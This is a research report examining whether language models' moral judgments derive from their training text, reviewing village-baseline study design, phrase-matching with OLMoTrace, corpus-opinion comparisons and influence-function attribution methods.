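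Missionaries complicate the comparison in two ways. They wrote down what people believed, and their books may have reached the training data. They also changed what people believed by teaching from the Bible, which is certainly in the training data. A villager who tells an interviewer in 2026 that a promise is sacred may be expressing an old local idea or one that a preacher introduced in her grandmother's time. Asking older people what their grandparents thought can help a little, as can comparing villages with and without a mission.

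When researchers put the same case to a model, they shouldn't name the people they are studying. If they do, the model may use ethnographies to predict what those people would say instead of giving its own verdict.

### Putting the promise to a village

To apply this to promises to the dying, a researcher would need a story with a local setting. In one version, a man promises his dying uncle that he will finish the fence around a garden. The uncle dies, the family abandons the garden, and the man leaves the fence unfinished. Nobody else heard the promise. In a second version, the uncle mentions the fence but the man promises nothing.

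Each person would hear one version and rate how badly the man behaved. The difference between the average ratings would show how much the promise matters, even if the villagers judge everything more harshly than the model does. The interviewer would then ask people to retell the story, to check that they hadn't taken it to be about a ghost or an inheritance.

Questions about AI should come after the moral questions, so that they can't influence the moral answers. They also need plain wording, because people may have used AI without knowing the term. An interviewer could ask whether the person has ever phoned or texted a service where a machine answered a question. Indirect exposure is harder to measure. The researchers could ask villagers who they went to for advice in the past year, then ask those advisers about their own use of AI. They could also find out whether the local radio station,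 clinic, school and church use AI to prepare what they tell people. Each person's exposure could then be scored as 0 for no known contact, 1 for hearing AI-written material, 2 for having an adviser who uses AI, or 3 for using AI directly.

The best comparison is with neighbours who speak the same language but have had more contact with AI. Suppose the model says that the man should have finished the fence. The possible results would then mean different things:

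| Villagers with little exposure | Neighbours with more exposure | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the model | Agree with the model | AI didn't give the less exposed villagers their view, but older shared sources, a shared disposition or the facts might have |
| Disagree | Agree | AI may have influenced the neighbours, but so may school, travel or religion |
| Agree | Disagree | Something has moved the neighbours away from a view that the villagers and the model share |
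| Disagree | Disagree | The model's view isn't the local one, or people understood the story differently |

The second row is the easiest to misinterpret. People with little exposure to AI tend to be older, poorer and less educated, and to speak languages that chatbots handle badly. Any of these differences might affect their views on promises, and so might family structure. Barrett and Saxe cite a re-analysis of the 2016 data which found that people in societies with tight kinship ties were less willing to excuse mistakes. If these societies also get AI later, a researcher could easily mistake an effect of kinship for an effect of AI.

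Matching people by age, schooling, income and religion removes some of these differences. A better method is to follow villages over time. Suppose a telephone advice service reaches some villages this year and others next year. If agreement with the model rises from 60% to 68% in the first group and from 60% to 63% in the second, the service probably accounts for about 5 of the 8 points, and whatever affected both groups accounts for the rest. This conclusion is much stronger if the provider chose the order at random.

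Such a study would have to be bigger than most anthropological ones. With 32 people in each of two groups, roughly the number that Barrett and colleagues had per society, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference on a yes-or-no question only if it were at least about 35 percentage points. To detect a difference of 21 points, the effect of the openly persuasive chatbot in the eight-week experiment, they would need about 90 people per group. People in one village also influence each other. If their answers correlated at just 0.1, thirty villagers would provide as much information as about eight unconnected people, and detecting 21 points would require around a dozen villages per group.

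These numbers matter less for a researcher who only wants a clean baseline. She has to show that AI hasn't influenced the people she interviews and then compare their answers with the model's, but she doesn't have to estimate the effect of AI.

### How AI can arrive with the researchers

The visiting researchers may be the main source of AI exposure. A researcher might draft the stories with a chatbot, and an interpreter might run them through a translation program. The local assistant who speaks English is probably the best-connected person in the village, and villagers may give the answers they think the assistant approves of. Software may then transcribe the recordings and sort the explanations into categories. At each step, a model could change the wording or meaning of a human judgment that is supposed to be independent.

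Reusing the stories from 2016 would solve the drafting problem, since no chatbot helped to write them, but models may have been trained on those stories and people's answers to them. New stories would avoid this, but a chatbot could influence how they are written. It is probably best for local people to make up new cases aloud, and for interpreters to work without AI tools. A second interpreter, who hasn't seen the original, can translate each story back as a check. Interviewers should record their own verdicts before they start, and the researchers should assign interviewers to villagers at random. If villagers' answers then vary with the interviewer's opinion, the interviewers have influenced the sample.

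The time for this comparison is limited. ITU's estimate of the number of people offline fell from 2.1 billion in 2025 to 2 billion in 2026. In the Global South, the share of working-age people using AI rose from 14.1% in the second half of 2025 to 16.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Most people there still don't use AI, but indirect contact probably spreads faster than use, because one teacher who uses a chatbot can reach a whole school.

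### What researchers owe the people they study

Seven university ethics boards in the United States, Canada, Britain and Slovakia approved the 2016 study, and all the participants gave informed consent. Consent would be more complicated in a study of AI exposure, because people need to know why the researchers chose them in order to agree freely, and that is hard to explain without telling them about AI. A short, neutral description before the interview seems a reasonable compromise, since it would expose people to the idea of AI but not to a chatbot's opinion about promises.

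The researchers' interests can also conflict with the villagers'. A village is most useful as a baseline while its people have little exposure to AI, but they may want medical screening or farming advice from AI. Researchers shouldn't protect their sample by delaying a service or discouraging anyone from using it. They can instead study existing differences in exposure, or work with a provider that can't reach every village at once anyway.

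Studies also burden the villagers, because interviews take them away from their work and a group that is both remote and well documented will attract one research team after another. A team can reduce this burden by paying people for their time and combining its questions with those of other teams. Villagers should also have a say in whether others may see their answers. Putting the answers online could contaminate the training data of future models, but if the researchers keep everything private, nobody can check their work. If the villagers agree, the team could let other researchers read the answers on a computer that isn't connected to the internet.

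## Can a moral judgment be traced to the text behind it?

Reworded and unpublished questions test a model's dependence on human writing through its answers. When the training text is public, researchers can also search it for phrases from a model's answer, or work out the average position expressed in the text on a question and compare it with the model's. Both methods find text that resembles a model's judgment, but neither shows that the text produced it.

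### Searching for the same words

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes the training data of its OLMo models, has built a tool for phrase matching. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it takes a model's answer and finds matching documents in five steps:

1. The program finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word somewhere in the training data, and keeps the longest version of each. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
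2. It multiplies together how common each word in a stretch is, and keeps the stretches with the lowest results. These tend to be long or to contain rare words. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), or about 23 for an average answer.
3. For each stretch it fetches up to ten documents that contain it, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
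5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer, giving more weight to rare words.

For one OLMo model, the program searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes under five seconds because the institute has already sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The program can then find a phrase the way a person finds a word in a dictionary. For example, when an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the program matched the line "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

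Tracing a moral judgment to the text behind it requires the full training data. A search engine is a poor substitute because it may omit results, and the web has changed since the developers collected their text.

The tool is better suited to tracing text about hobbits than moral judgments, because its second step favours rare words and moral language consists mostly of common ones, such as "wrong", "promise" and "should". If a model told the woman that it would be wrong to break her word, the tool might well discard that phrase and keep one about unpublished manuscripts.

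### What matching found in moral answers

*One Model, Many Morals* used OLMoTrace as part of a larger comparison of 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models judged whether acts were permissible and explained their reasoning. The researchers compared the verdicts with human ones using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect match. On a set of dilemmas that people had judged separately in each language, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

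We would expect roughly this order if models got their verdicts from text, because so much more of the text is in English. But the models may also understand Hindi less well. The copying explanation fits poorly with the results on dilemmas written and judged by Chinese speakers, where the models did best in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. If the models drew on Chinese writers when they answered in Chinese, they should have done best in Chinese.

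The researchers traced the answers of only one of the 13 models, OLMo-2-32B. In 26,382 English answers, about 3.1% of tokens matched the training data word for word. This share was the same for correct and incorrect answers. On the separately judged dilemmas, it ranged from 1.8% in Hindi to 3.9% in Russian. Of the matching text, 86% was in the model's step-by-step reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the verdict itself. The researchers conclude that the model abstracts from many varied sources rather than reproducing them.

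The 3.1% can't support much of that conclusion because it leaves out every match that the program discarded in its second step. It is also oddly low. No two stretches start at the same token, so one stretch for every 20 tokens should cover at least 5% of an answer. The researchers also capped how common a matching phrase could be, which may explain the gap. If it doesn't, the figure may be the number of matching stretches per token, and the share of matching text would then be several times higher.

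Some of the matches have nothing to do with morality. The model sometimes repeated wording from the question or used stock formatting phrases. StarCoder, a collection of computer code that is an unlikely source of the model's ethics, supplied a much larger share of the retrieved documents when the model answered in Chinese than when it answered in English.

Little of the matching text was in the verdicts, which is also unsurprising because each verdict is a word or a single digit. "Permissible" appears in a great many documents, so a program that searches for distinctive wording can't distinguish a copied verdict from an original one.

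The main problem is that a view can be copied without its words. Suppose OLMo tells the woman, "You gave him your word, and his death doesn't release you from it." That sentence may appear nowhere in its training data, while thousands of sermons and novels in the data make the same point in other words. The program would find no match, even if the model's view came entirely from them. The program can also match a text that rejects the view, such as an essay arguing that people who say "a promise is a promise" are fools.

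Rewording makes exact matching less reliable, even when the source is known to exist. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which some names had changed, scoring how well it ranked the true source first. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points (out of 100) below a method that compares many small fragments of each passage. Moral arguments vary in wording far more than code does, so exact matching probably misses even more of their sources.

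Low overlap is evidence that the model doesn't often recite text, but very weak evidence about whether it copies opinions. The researchers say a match doesn't establish that a document caused a judgment, and Liu and colleagues give the same warning about their tool.

### Which stage of training do the matches come from?

*One Model, Many Morals* reports that 96.4% of the documents retrieved for English answers came from pretraining. This sounds like evidence that the model learned its moral reasoning there, but almost all of the training documents are pretraining documents. The counts that Liu and colleagues give for the same model allow a comparison (mid-training is a shorter stage on selected text, between pretraining and post-training):

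| Stage | Share of all training documents | Share of retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Mid-training | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Post-training | 0.05% | 2.8% |

The retrieved documents came from pretraining slightly less often than documents picked at random would have, and from post-training about 50 times as often. The model may have learned much of its moral reasoning from the example answers in post-training. But those examples are also written in the style of a chatbot explaining itself, so they would share phrases with the model's answers wherever its views came from. *One Model, Many Morals* considers this similarity in style as an explanation for the larger post-training share in other languages, and it applies to English as well.

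The researchers also argue that models reason alike in different languages even though the matching documents differ, so the similarity can't come from shared sources. They found that weighing outcomes was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties was. But they measured this in Qwen-3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and traced documents for OLMo-2-32B, while the comparison would need both results from the same model. Also, an exact match for a Russian phrase will nearly always be in a Russian document, so the matching documents would differ between languages even if the model had learned all its ethics from English books.

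### When counting phrases works

Phrase matching works better when the wording is fixed and researchers can check each stage of training separately. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, applied it to what chatbots say about their own minds. Chatbots usually give a stock denial when asked whether they are conscious. Šekrst counted such phrases in two pretraining corpora and two collections of post-training data. The study also tracked the behavior of two families of small models at 66 points during pretraining, and of one family after each stage of post-training.

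The denial was almost absent from the pretraining text and common in the much smaller post-training collections. Learning from example answers made the models speak as an AI by default, and learning from preferred and rejected answers then suppressed claims to be conscious. Without the formatting that marks a chat, the trained models largely went back to their earlier behaviour. This is good evidence that the denial comes from post-training, because the phrase becomes common and the behaviour changes at the same stage.

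Šekrst argues that a statement a model was trained to make is no evidence that the statement is true, whether the model is claiming consciousness or denying it. A similar argument applies to moral verdicts. If developers had trained a model on an example in which the assistant tells someone to keep a deathbed promise, the same advice from the model would mainly be evidence of what the developers wanted.

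Most moral verdicts are harder to trace than a model's denial that it is conscious. Before chatbots, hardly anyone had reason to write "as an AI, I am not conscious", whereas people have condemned broken promises in writing for thousands of years. That condemnation will be in the pretraining text, the example answers and the ratings, and if it is common in all three, counting how often it appears can't show which one the model's verdict came from.

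### Comparing a model with the average view in its training text

Researchers can avoid the problem of wording by comparing positions. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) did this for 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and gay adoption. Political scientists had already surveyed between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans on each case. In one, the Court decided that states could not ban religious gatherings during the pandemic, and 53.6% of respondents agreed.

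Xu and colleagues asked eight models each question 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and recorded how often each model sided with the Court. To measure support for the Court's decisions in the training text, they searched five public corpora for documents containing keywords about each case. Meta's Llama-3-70B rated each document's support for the decision from 1 to 5, and they averaged the ratings. This gave them one number per case for each model, corpus and group of people, and they could correlate these numbers across the 32 cases.

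Two versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither correlated significantly with public opinion, but with only 32 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so a weak link may have gone undetected. The true value of the 0.63 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.8.

Xu and colleagues used the Williams test to check whether each model was closer to its corpus than to people. It tests whether the difference between two correlations is larger than chance would explain, which doesn't follow from one being significant and the other not. The test also accounts for both correlations coming from the same answers to the same 32 cases, and for any agreement between the corpus and the people. An ordinary test would assume that the correlations come from separate data. Both versions of OLMo were significantly closer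 to Dolma than to any of the human groups.

The test was inconclusive for Llama-3-70B. The model correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a public corpus similar to its training data, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could easily be chance. If the corpus and the Democrats correlated at 0.5 with each other, the gap would have to be about 0.3 to be significant with 32 cases, and a gap of 0.05 would need about a thousand cases. The higher correlation with the corpus is therefore not enough to call Llama a copy of it, because the data fit a copy of Democratic opinion about as well.

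### Whose opinions are in the corpus?

The OLMo result affects how we should read the other comparisons in this report. People wrote most of Dolma, yet OLMo's views on these cases did not match those of the survey respondents. The people who write about the Supreme Court online are not a random sample of Americans, and journalists and campaigners probably write much more about it than most people do.

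So a model that disagrees with a human baseline may still be repeating the views of other humans. If 70% of survey respondents think the woman need not publish the novel, and the model's answer is that she must, the model might have reached that answer independently, or it might have learned it from the writing of novelists, who have an interest in dying writers getting published. Researchers who want to treat disagreement as a sign of independence need to compare the model's answers with both the public's views and the training text.

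Comparing a model's verdicts with the corpus average can also miss copying. Suppose a fifth of the documents on some question take one side, and post-training has taught the model to write like those documents. Its verdicts might then have no correlation with the corpus average, even though they all come from the corpus. Similarly, a student in Barnett's exam hall who copied only from the neighbour with the neatest handwriting would be as dependent as one who copied the majority.

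### How good are the measurements?

Xu and colleagues needed keywords to find relevant documents. For a court case, these can include the names of the parties, which few unrelated documents would mention together, but moral questions rarely have names. A search for "promise" and "deathbed" would miss a story in which a daughter scatters her father's ashes where he asked, and would return many irrelevant documents, such as reviews of promising films. It would also be hard to rate a novel in which nobody states an opinion but the man who breaks his vow comes to a bad end.

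Long documents were another problem. For the case on gay adoption, the search of Dolma matched 113 documents with an average length of about 11,000 words. The researchers could use only those under 4,000 words, which left 59. The results stayed stable when they dropped a random fifth of the documents, but this check can't show whether including the long ones would have changed the results.

Using a model to rate the documents is more worrying. Llama-3-70B's ratings correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of a sample, which isn't much lower than the 0.76 between two human raters. But Llama was also one of the eight models being tested. If it tends to rate an ambiguous article about the death penalty as supporting its own answer, the corpus will appear to match that answer. The other models' apparent agreement with the corpus may be inflated too, since different models tend to make the same mistakes.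 Part of the apparent agreement between OLMo and Dolma could therefore be agreement between OLMo and Llama.

GPT-4o was also significantly closer to three of the corpora than to people, though OpenAI hasn't said what it trained the model on. The simplest explanation is that its training data resembled these corpora, but a bias in Llama's ratings would have the same effect. Human raters could settle this at modest cost by rating a few hundred documents.

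### Models with separate training data

If models reflect their own training text, models trained on different text should differ where the texts differ. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) chose three model families whose training data doesn't overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used language models that weren't among those tested to classify about 1.4 million documents from the training data. Using separate models avoids the most direct form of the problem with Llama.

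They then compared the models and their training text on eight policy issues, such as welfare, migration and environmental protection. For the text, they subtracted the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it and divided by the total of the two. For the models, they took 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party and collected 2,160 answers to each, using many wordings. The correlation between a model and its training text averaged 0.88 and was significant in six of the seven comparisons. The exception was Pythia (0.66), which often failed to give a usable answer.

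This figure is much higher than the one Xu and colleagues found, but it rests on only eight issues, and positions on all eight may reflect little more than a general left or right leaning. Some of the policies are left-wing, like expanding welfare, and others are right-wing, like restricting migration. A model and a corpus that both lean left will tend to support the left-wing policies and oppose the right-wing ones, so their positions will correlate highly even if they agree on nothing more specific. All the corpora leaned left, with 1.7 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

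The corpora were also too similar for the comparison to work as intended. Although they share no documents, the positions of the pretraining corpora correlated with each other at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate with the other corpus at 0.71 or more, and most likely at about 0.84. Swapping the corpus labels would therefore barely change the results. The data can't distinguish a model that reflects its own training text from one that reflects the web in general, or what educated English speakers tend to think.

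Cases where one model differs from the rest are the most telling, and there was only one. Only Pythia tended slightly to support restricting migration, even though its training text, like that of the other models, opposed restrictions. So many answers were unusable, however, that this may be noise.

It is also unclear which stage of training matters most. OLMo 3's correlation with its training text was already 0.91 to 0.92 before post-training, and rose only to 0.96 after the model learned from example answers. Ceron and colleagues take this to mean that pretraining had already established the match. But the example answers leaned the same way as the pretraining text, only more strongly, so learning from them couldn't change the correlation much. Bhatia and colleagues' finding that example answers largely determine a model's stances could still be true. To test it with this method, researchers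 would need a model whose pretraining and post-training data leaned in opposite directions.

### Do moral categories come from the corpus?

Researchers have also looked inside models for traces of the training text. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how three small models from the Allen Institute represent care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concept, Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier to distinguish moral sentences from similar neutral ones using the model's internal activity. Each classifier gives a direction in that activity, and concepts that the model treats as related should have similar directions.

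The six moral directions were distinct but related. Their average similarity was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six nonmoral concepts (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). This pattern appeared within the first few thousand steps of pretraining, long before any post-training.

Moral psychologists expect care, fairness and liberty to form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of these groups. Care and sanctity paired most consistently. He attributes this to "corpus statistics", roughly how people use these ideas together in writing.

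That may be right, but he never counted anything in the corpus. He inferred the explanation from not finding the expected groups, which his test could hardly have found. There are only ten ways to split six categories into two groups of three, so chance alone would produce a perfect result one time in ten. A Claude model also wrote the sentences, so they may reflect how Claude connects care and sanctity. The training data of these models is public, so it would be fairly easy to check whether writers mention care and sanctity together more often than, say, care and fairness.

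Yu and colleagues added the direction for a moral category to the models' internal activity while the models were answering, and the answers shifted predictably. This shows that models do use these categories when they judge. But the experiment changed the models and not their training data, so it doesn't show where the categories came from.

### From correlation to cause

A correlation between a model's judgments and its training text doesn't show what caused it, just as the agreement between the woman and the chatbot doesn't. The text might resemble something else that shaped the model, such as the opinions of its raters. To find out, researchers have to change something, such as the training text, and check whether the model's judgments change.

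In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied government propaganda using several methods. They documented text from state-coordinated media in open training corpora, ran pretraining experiments to see how such text affects a model, and then examined commercial models. They also report that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. They call this result correlational, which is why they needed the other studies.

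The same sequence would work for a moral question. Researchers could search an open corpus for documents about promises to the dying, train one model with them and one without, and check whether commercial models behave like the one trained with them. Retraining makes this a causal test, and the search identifies which documents to remove. Influence functions, which estimate a document's effect without retraining, could narrow that list.

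### The data nobody outside can search

All the tracing so far has used models whose training data is public, but the leading developers keep theirs secret. Xu and colleagues note that many commercial providers do not disclose even the size or source of their training data. Machidon and colleagues compared people's moral verdicts with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose training data is secret, so nobody outside the companies can look for the sources of the agreement that the study found.

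Open models are an imperfect substitute for closed ones such as Claude. Public pretraining corpora are much alike and Claude's is probably similar, so a view that is widespread in Dolma is very likely widespread in Claude's training data. But post-training differs from company to company, and the leading companies do far more of it. Šekrst says that a trace is specific to how developers built a particular model, and that each family of models would need its own study.

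The companies could do the tracing themselves, since OLMoTrace works for anyone with access to the full training data, and its core is free to use. But they have reasons not to let outsiders search. Liu and colleagues warn that such a tool makes copyrighted and personal material in the data easier to find. As a compromise, a company could let an independent auditor submit phrases and see only how many documents match at each stage of training. That would be enough for a count like Šekrst's, but not for judging what position the documents take.

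Letting the auditor read the post-training data on particular moral topics would be even more useful. This is a small request, because post-training data made up only 1.7 million of the OLMo model's 3.2 billion training documents, and probably only a handful of those 1.7 million are about promises to the dead. Developers also chose the post-training documents deliberately, so an auditor who found an example telling someone to keep a deathbed promise would learn something definite about why the chatbot gives that advice.

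## Can the influence of each document be calculated?

The most direct way to find out whether a document shaped a model's verdict would be to retrain the model without that document and see whether the verdict changes. The OLMo model with 3.2 billion training documents would have to be retrained 3.2 billion times to test every document this way. Even that wouldn't be enough, because two models trained on the same data can answer differently by chance, and this noise can easily hide the effect of one document. Halving the error from this noise takes four times as many models, according to a calculation in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022).

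Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a document were left out of training, without retraining the model. Koh and Liang adapted them from statistics to neural networks in 2017, and researchers have since applied them to language models. They come closer to identifying causes than phrase matching does, because they estimate how training on a document affects the model, rather than counting the words the document shares with an answer. Researchers can use them to find documents worth investigating, but can't use them to show that a verdict is independent of human writing.

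### What the formula does

To use an influence function, a researcher needs to express the verdict as a number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). The researcher can use a margin, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "wrong" minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to "not wrong". The verdict "wrong" is unsuitable by itself because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves it the same.

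If f is this margin and N is the number of training documents, the formula, in the form that Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, is

f without the document − f with it ≈ (1/N) × ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

- **∇ℓ** is the gradient of the document's loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the document, and the gradient lists how much the loss would rise if each parameter went up slightly. Training on the document pushes the parameters towards a lower loss, and removing it takes that push away.
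- **H⁻¹** is the inverse of the curvature matrix. H records how steeply the average loss over all the documents rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. Its inverse turns the missing push into a movement. Where the other documents hold the parameters firmly in place, losing one document hardly moves them.
- **∇f** is the gradient of the verdict, which lists how much the margin would change if each parameter went up slightly.

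Multiplying these together gives a single number. If it is negative, the model would have been less likely to output "wrong" without the document, so the document supported that verdict.

The difficulty is the size of H, which has a row and a column for every parameter. Dai and colleagues used models with about 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but H for one of them would still have about 4.5 quadrillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it. The crudest approach leaves H out and compares the two gradients directly. K-FAC, which is more accurate, replaces H with a pair of much smaller matrices for each layer.

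The formula also assumes that training continued until no small change in the parameters could reduce the average loss, but developers rarely train language models for that long. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) notes that influence functions are then sometimes poor predictors of the effects of retraining. They better predict what happens when researchers remove a document but penalise the model for departing from its original predictions. For a language model, then, the score mostly describes how sensitive the finished model is to a document, and may not show what the model would have been like if it had never seen that document.

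### A thousand documents with no influence

Suppose a model's rating of an act is the mean of the scores given by 1,000 documents, and every document scores the act −1. The rating is then −1. Removing any one document leaves the mean at −1, so by this measure each document has zero influence, even though the rating comes entirely from these documents.

Retraining the model 1,000 times, leaving out a different document each time, would give the same zeros, so the approximations don't cause them.

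The same problem arises when the influences aren't exactly zero. Suppose the model starts with a neutral view that counts as much as ten documents scoring 0. Its rating is then about −0.99. Removing one document changes this by about 0.00001, so the 1,000 influences add up to about 0.01. But removing all 1,000 documents changes the rating by 0.99, from −0.99 to 0, so the sum misses about 99% of the effect.

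Small individual influences are therefore not evidence of independence. If all three friends whose answers Barnett's Dawn looks at agree, she would give the same answer without any one of them, but she is still copying. The same would happen with deathbed promises. So many authors have condemned breaking them that the model could easily reach the same judgment without any particular sermon or novel. We should expect large influences mainly for unusual views, where few other documents could replace a missing one.

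Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found this pattern in a real language model. They trained 1,000 copies of the model, each on a random half of 1,500 questions with answers, and compared the copies that had seen a given record with those that hadn't. Training on a unique record improved the model's prediction of that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with four near-copies in the data. But when asked the questions, the models reproduced the answers to the near-copied records about five times as well. The models had learned these answers better, and each record had less influence because its near-copies contained the same information.

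Meeus and colleagues also found that, for unique records, the most influential record had about nine times as much influence as the next one, but only 1.3 times as much for records with near-copies. Documents with similar scores may therefore be redundant, and researchers should check for this, although it may also be that none of them matters much.

### Scoring groups of documents

The obvious remedy is to estimate the influence of a whole group, such as every document that discusses promises to the dying. The true effect of the group is the difference between the verdict of a model trained without any of it and the verdict of the full model. Researchers usually estimate this by adding up the individual scores, which is the calculation that went wrong above. (When they add documents instead of removing them, the error goes the other way. Two near-copies may each look valuable, but the second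 adds little once the model has the first.)

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for every pair of documents in the group. The correction is positive if both documents change the model in ways that affect the result similarly, and negative if they change it in opposite ways. In six tests with small models, mostly simple classifiers, the corrected estimates tracked the results of actual retraining substantially better than the plain sums did.

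Their correction wouldn't fix the estimate for the thousand documents, though. It accounts for a curved relationship between the parameters and the result, but in that example the rating is the only parameter, so the relationship is a straight line. The estimate fails because the formula extrapolates from very small changes in the parameter, and removing all the documents changes it a lot. Removing everything people have written about promises would also be a very large change, so researchers would probably have to retrain the model to learn its effect.

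### Do high scores find the right documents?

In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues published *Under the Influence*, a controlled test of whether high-scoring documents influenced what the model learned. They trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences were probably why the full model got these questions right, so those sentences should have received the highest scores.

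For sentences like "There are few cars" (as opposed to "There are all cars"), up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the construction. For words like "himself", the figure was at most 30%, compared with 100% for an ordinary keyword search. For facts, the figure was at most 35%.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. Learning from "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "the boy hurt himself". But for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, the sentences often mentioned only one of the two places. In one set of results, 66% mentioned only one and 19% mentioned both. Likewise, the highest-scoring documents for a verdict on the broken promise might be about novelists or funerals and be irrelevant to whether promises are binding.

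One way to reduce this problem is to score each document by how much more it supports the correct sentence than the incorrect one. Sindlinger and colleagues found this essential for two of their four constructions. For moral judgments, the score would be support for "wrong" minus support for "not wrong", as in the margin above.

A document's calculated influence also depends on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity in meaning, or shared words. Different kinds of methods produced rankings of the training data that agreed little, and the amount of agreement depended on the task. Two researchers using different methods could therefore trace the same verdict to different documents.

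### Do the scores predict what happens when the data changes?

Removing a relevant document won't necessarily change the model. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) examines sources of error in a related group of methods, which follow the training run step by step instead of relying only on the finished model. It compares the methods' estimates with the results of actually leaving an example out of a training step.

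The biggest error they could correct came from assuming a simpler training algorithm than the one most developers now use. For GPT-2, correcting this raised the estimates' rank correlation with real retraining from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the size of the training steps. For the larger Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. In small image-recognition networks, the estimates were also worse for examples seen early in training, because errors build up with every later step. If the same is true of language models, estimates for pretraining documents will be especially poor, since a model may train on trillions more tokens after a given sermon.

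Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested influence scores on four open models, looking for the example answers in post-training that taught a model to decline questions nobody can answer. Deleting the highest- or lowest-scoring 2.5% of examples, or counting them twice, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. But when the researchers rewrote only the answers in examples chosen by score, the models' behaviour changed in the intended direction, and by much more than when they rewrote random examples. The scores helped identify examples that could change the model, but did not predict what deleting them would do. Part of the reason may be that the remaining 97.5% taught much the same lesson.

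Deletion worked better in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models on data in which half the examples were faulty, such as bad medical advice. Training on such data can make a model behave badly in general. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the models' answers substantially less "evil", as rated by another model. But tracing this behaviour is much easier than finding the source of a view that most authors share, because the behaviour came from a distinct set of examples that the researchers had added.

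Kowal and colleagues also changed what the score measures. Ordinary influence functions start from a particular answer and tend to favour documents with similar wording. *Concept-level attribution* starts from a direction in the model's internal activity that represents an idea, such as evil, and estimates which documents strengthen it. Their version removed the bad behaviour at least as well as the ordinary method. Since Yu and colleagues found such directions for moral concerns, a researcher could try to estimate which documents taught a model about loyalty or fairness. That would not explain why the model gave loyalty more weight than the woman's wish to get rid of a tedious novel.

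### Learning a rule from indirect evidence

Dai and colleagues' October 2026 study of grammar is the closest precedent for a moral test. They examined what a model learns a rule from, setting aside direct examples of it. For instance, English speakers say "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", not "herself", because the pronoun has to match "adults". A direct example would be another sentence with a clause like "who left Victoria" in the middle. An indirect one is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has no such clause but still shows "themselves" matching its subject.

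The researchers trained five small models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical rules, they then:

1. scored every sentence for its influence on the model's preference for correct over incorrect sentences;
2. filtered out direct examples with handwritten rules;
3. took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that were left, about 2.5% of the text;
4. retrained the models without those sentences, and separately without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency;
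5. tested the new models on sentences that they hadn't used to calculate the scores.

For every rule and every starting model, removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones. The difference ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the evidence for one rule reduced accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points and on other rules by only 0.3. Checking the scores this way required 270 retrained models and about 5,700 hours on graphics processors.

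The full models were right 82% of the time on a rule about the word "only", but this knowledge was fragile. Removing the influential sentences from the training data lowered accuracy by 42 points more than removing random ones. So a model's confident judgment about promises could also depend on a fairly small part of its training data.

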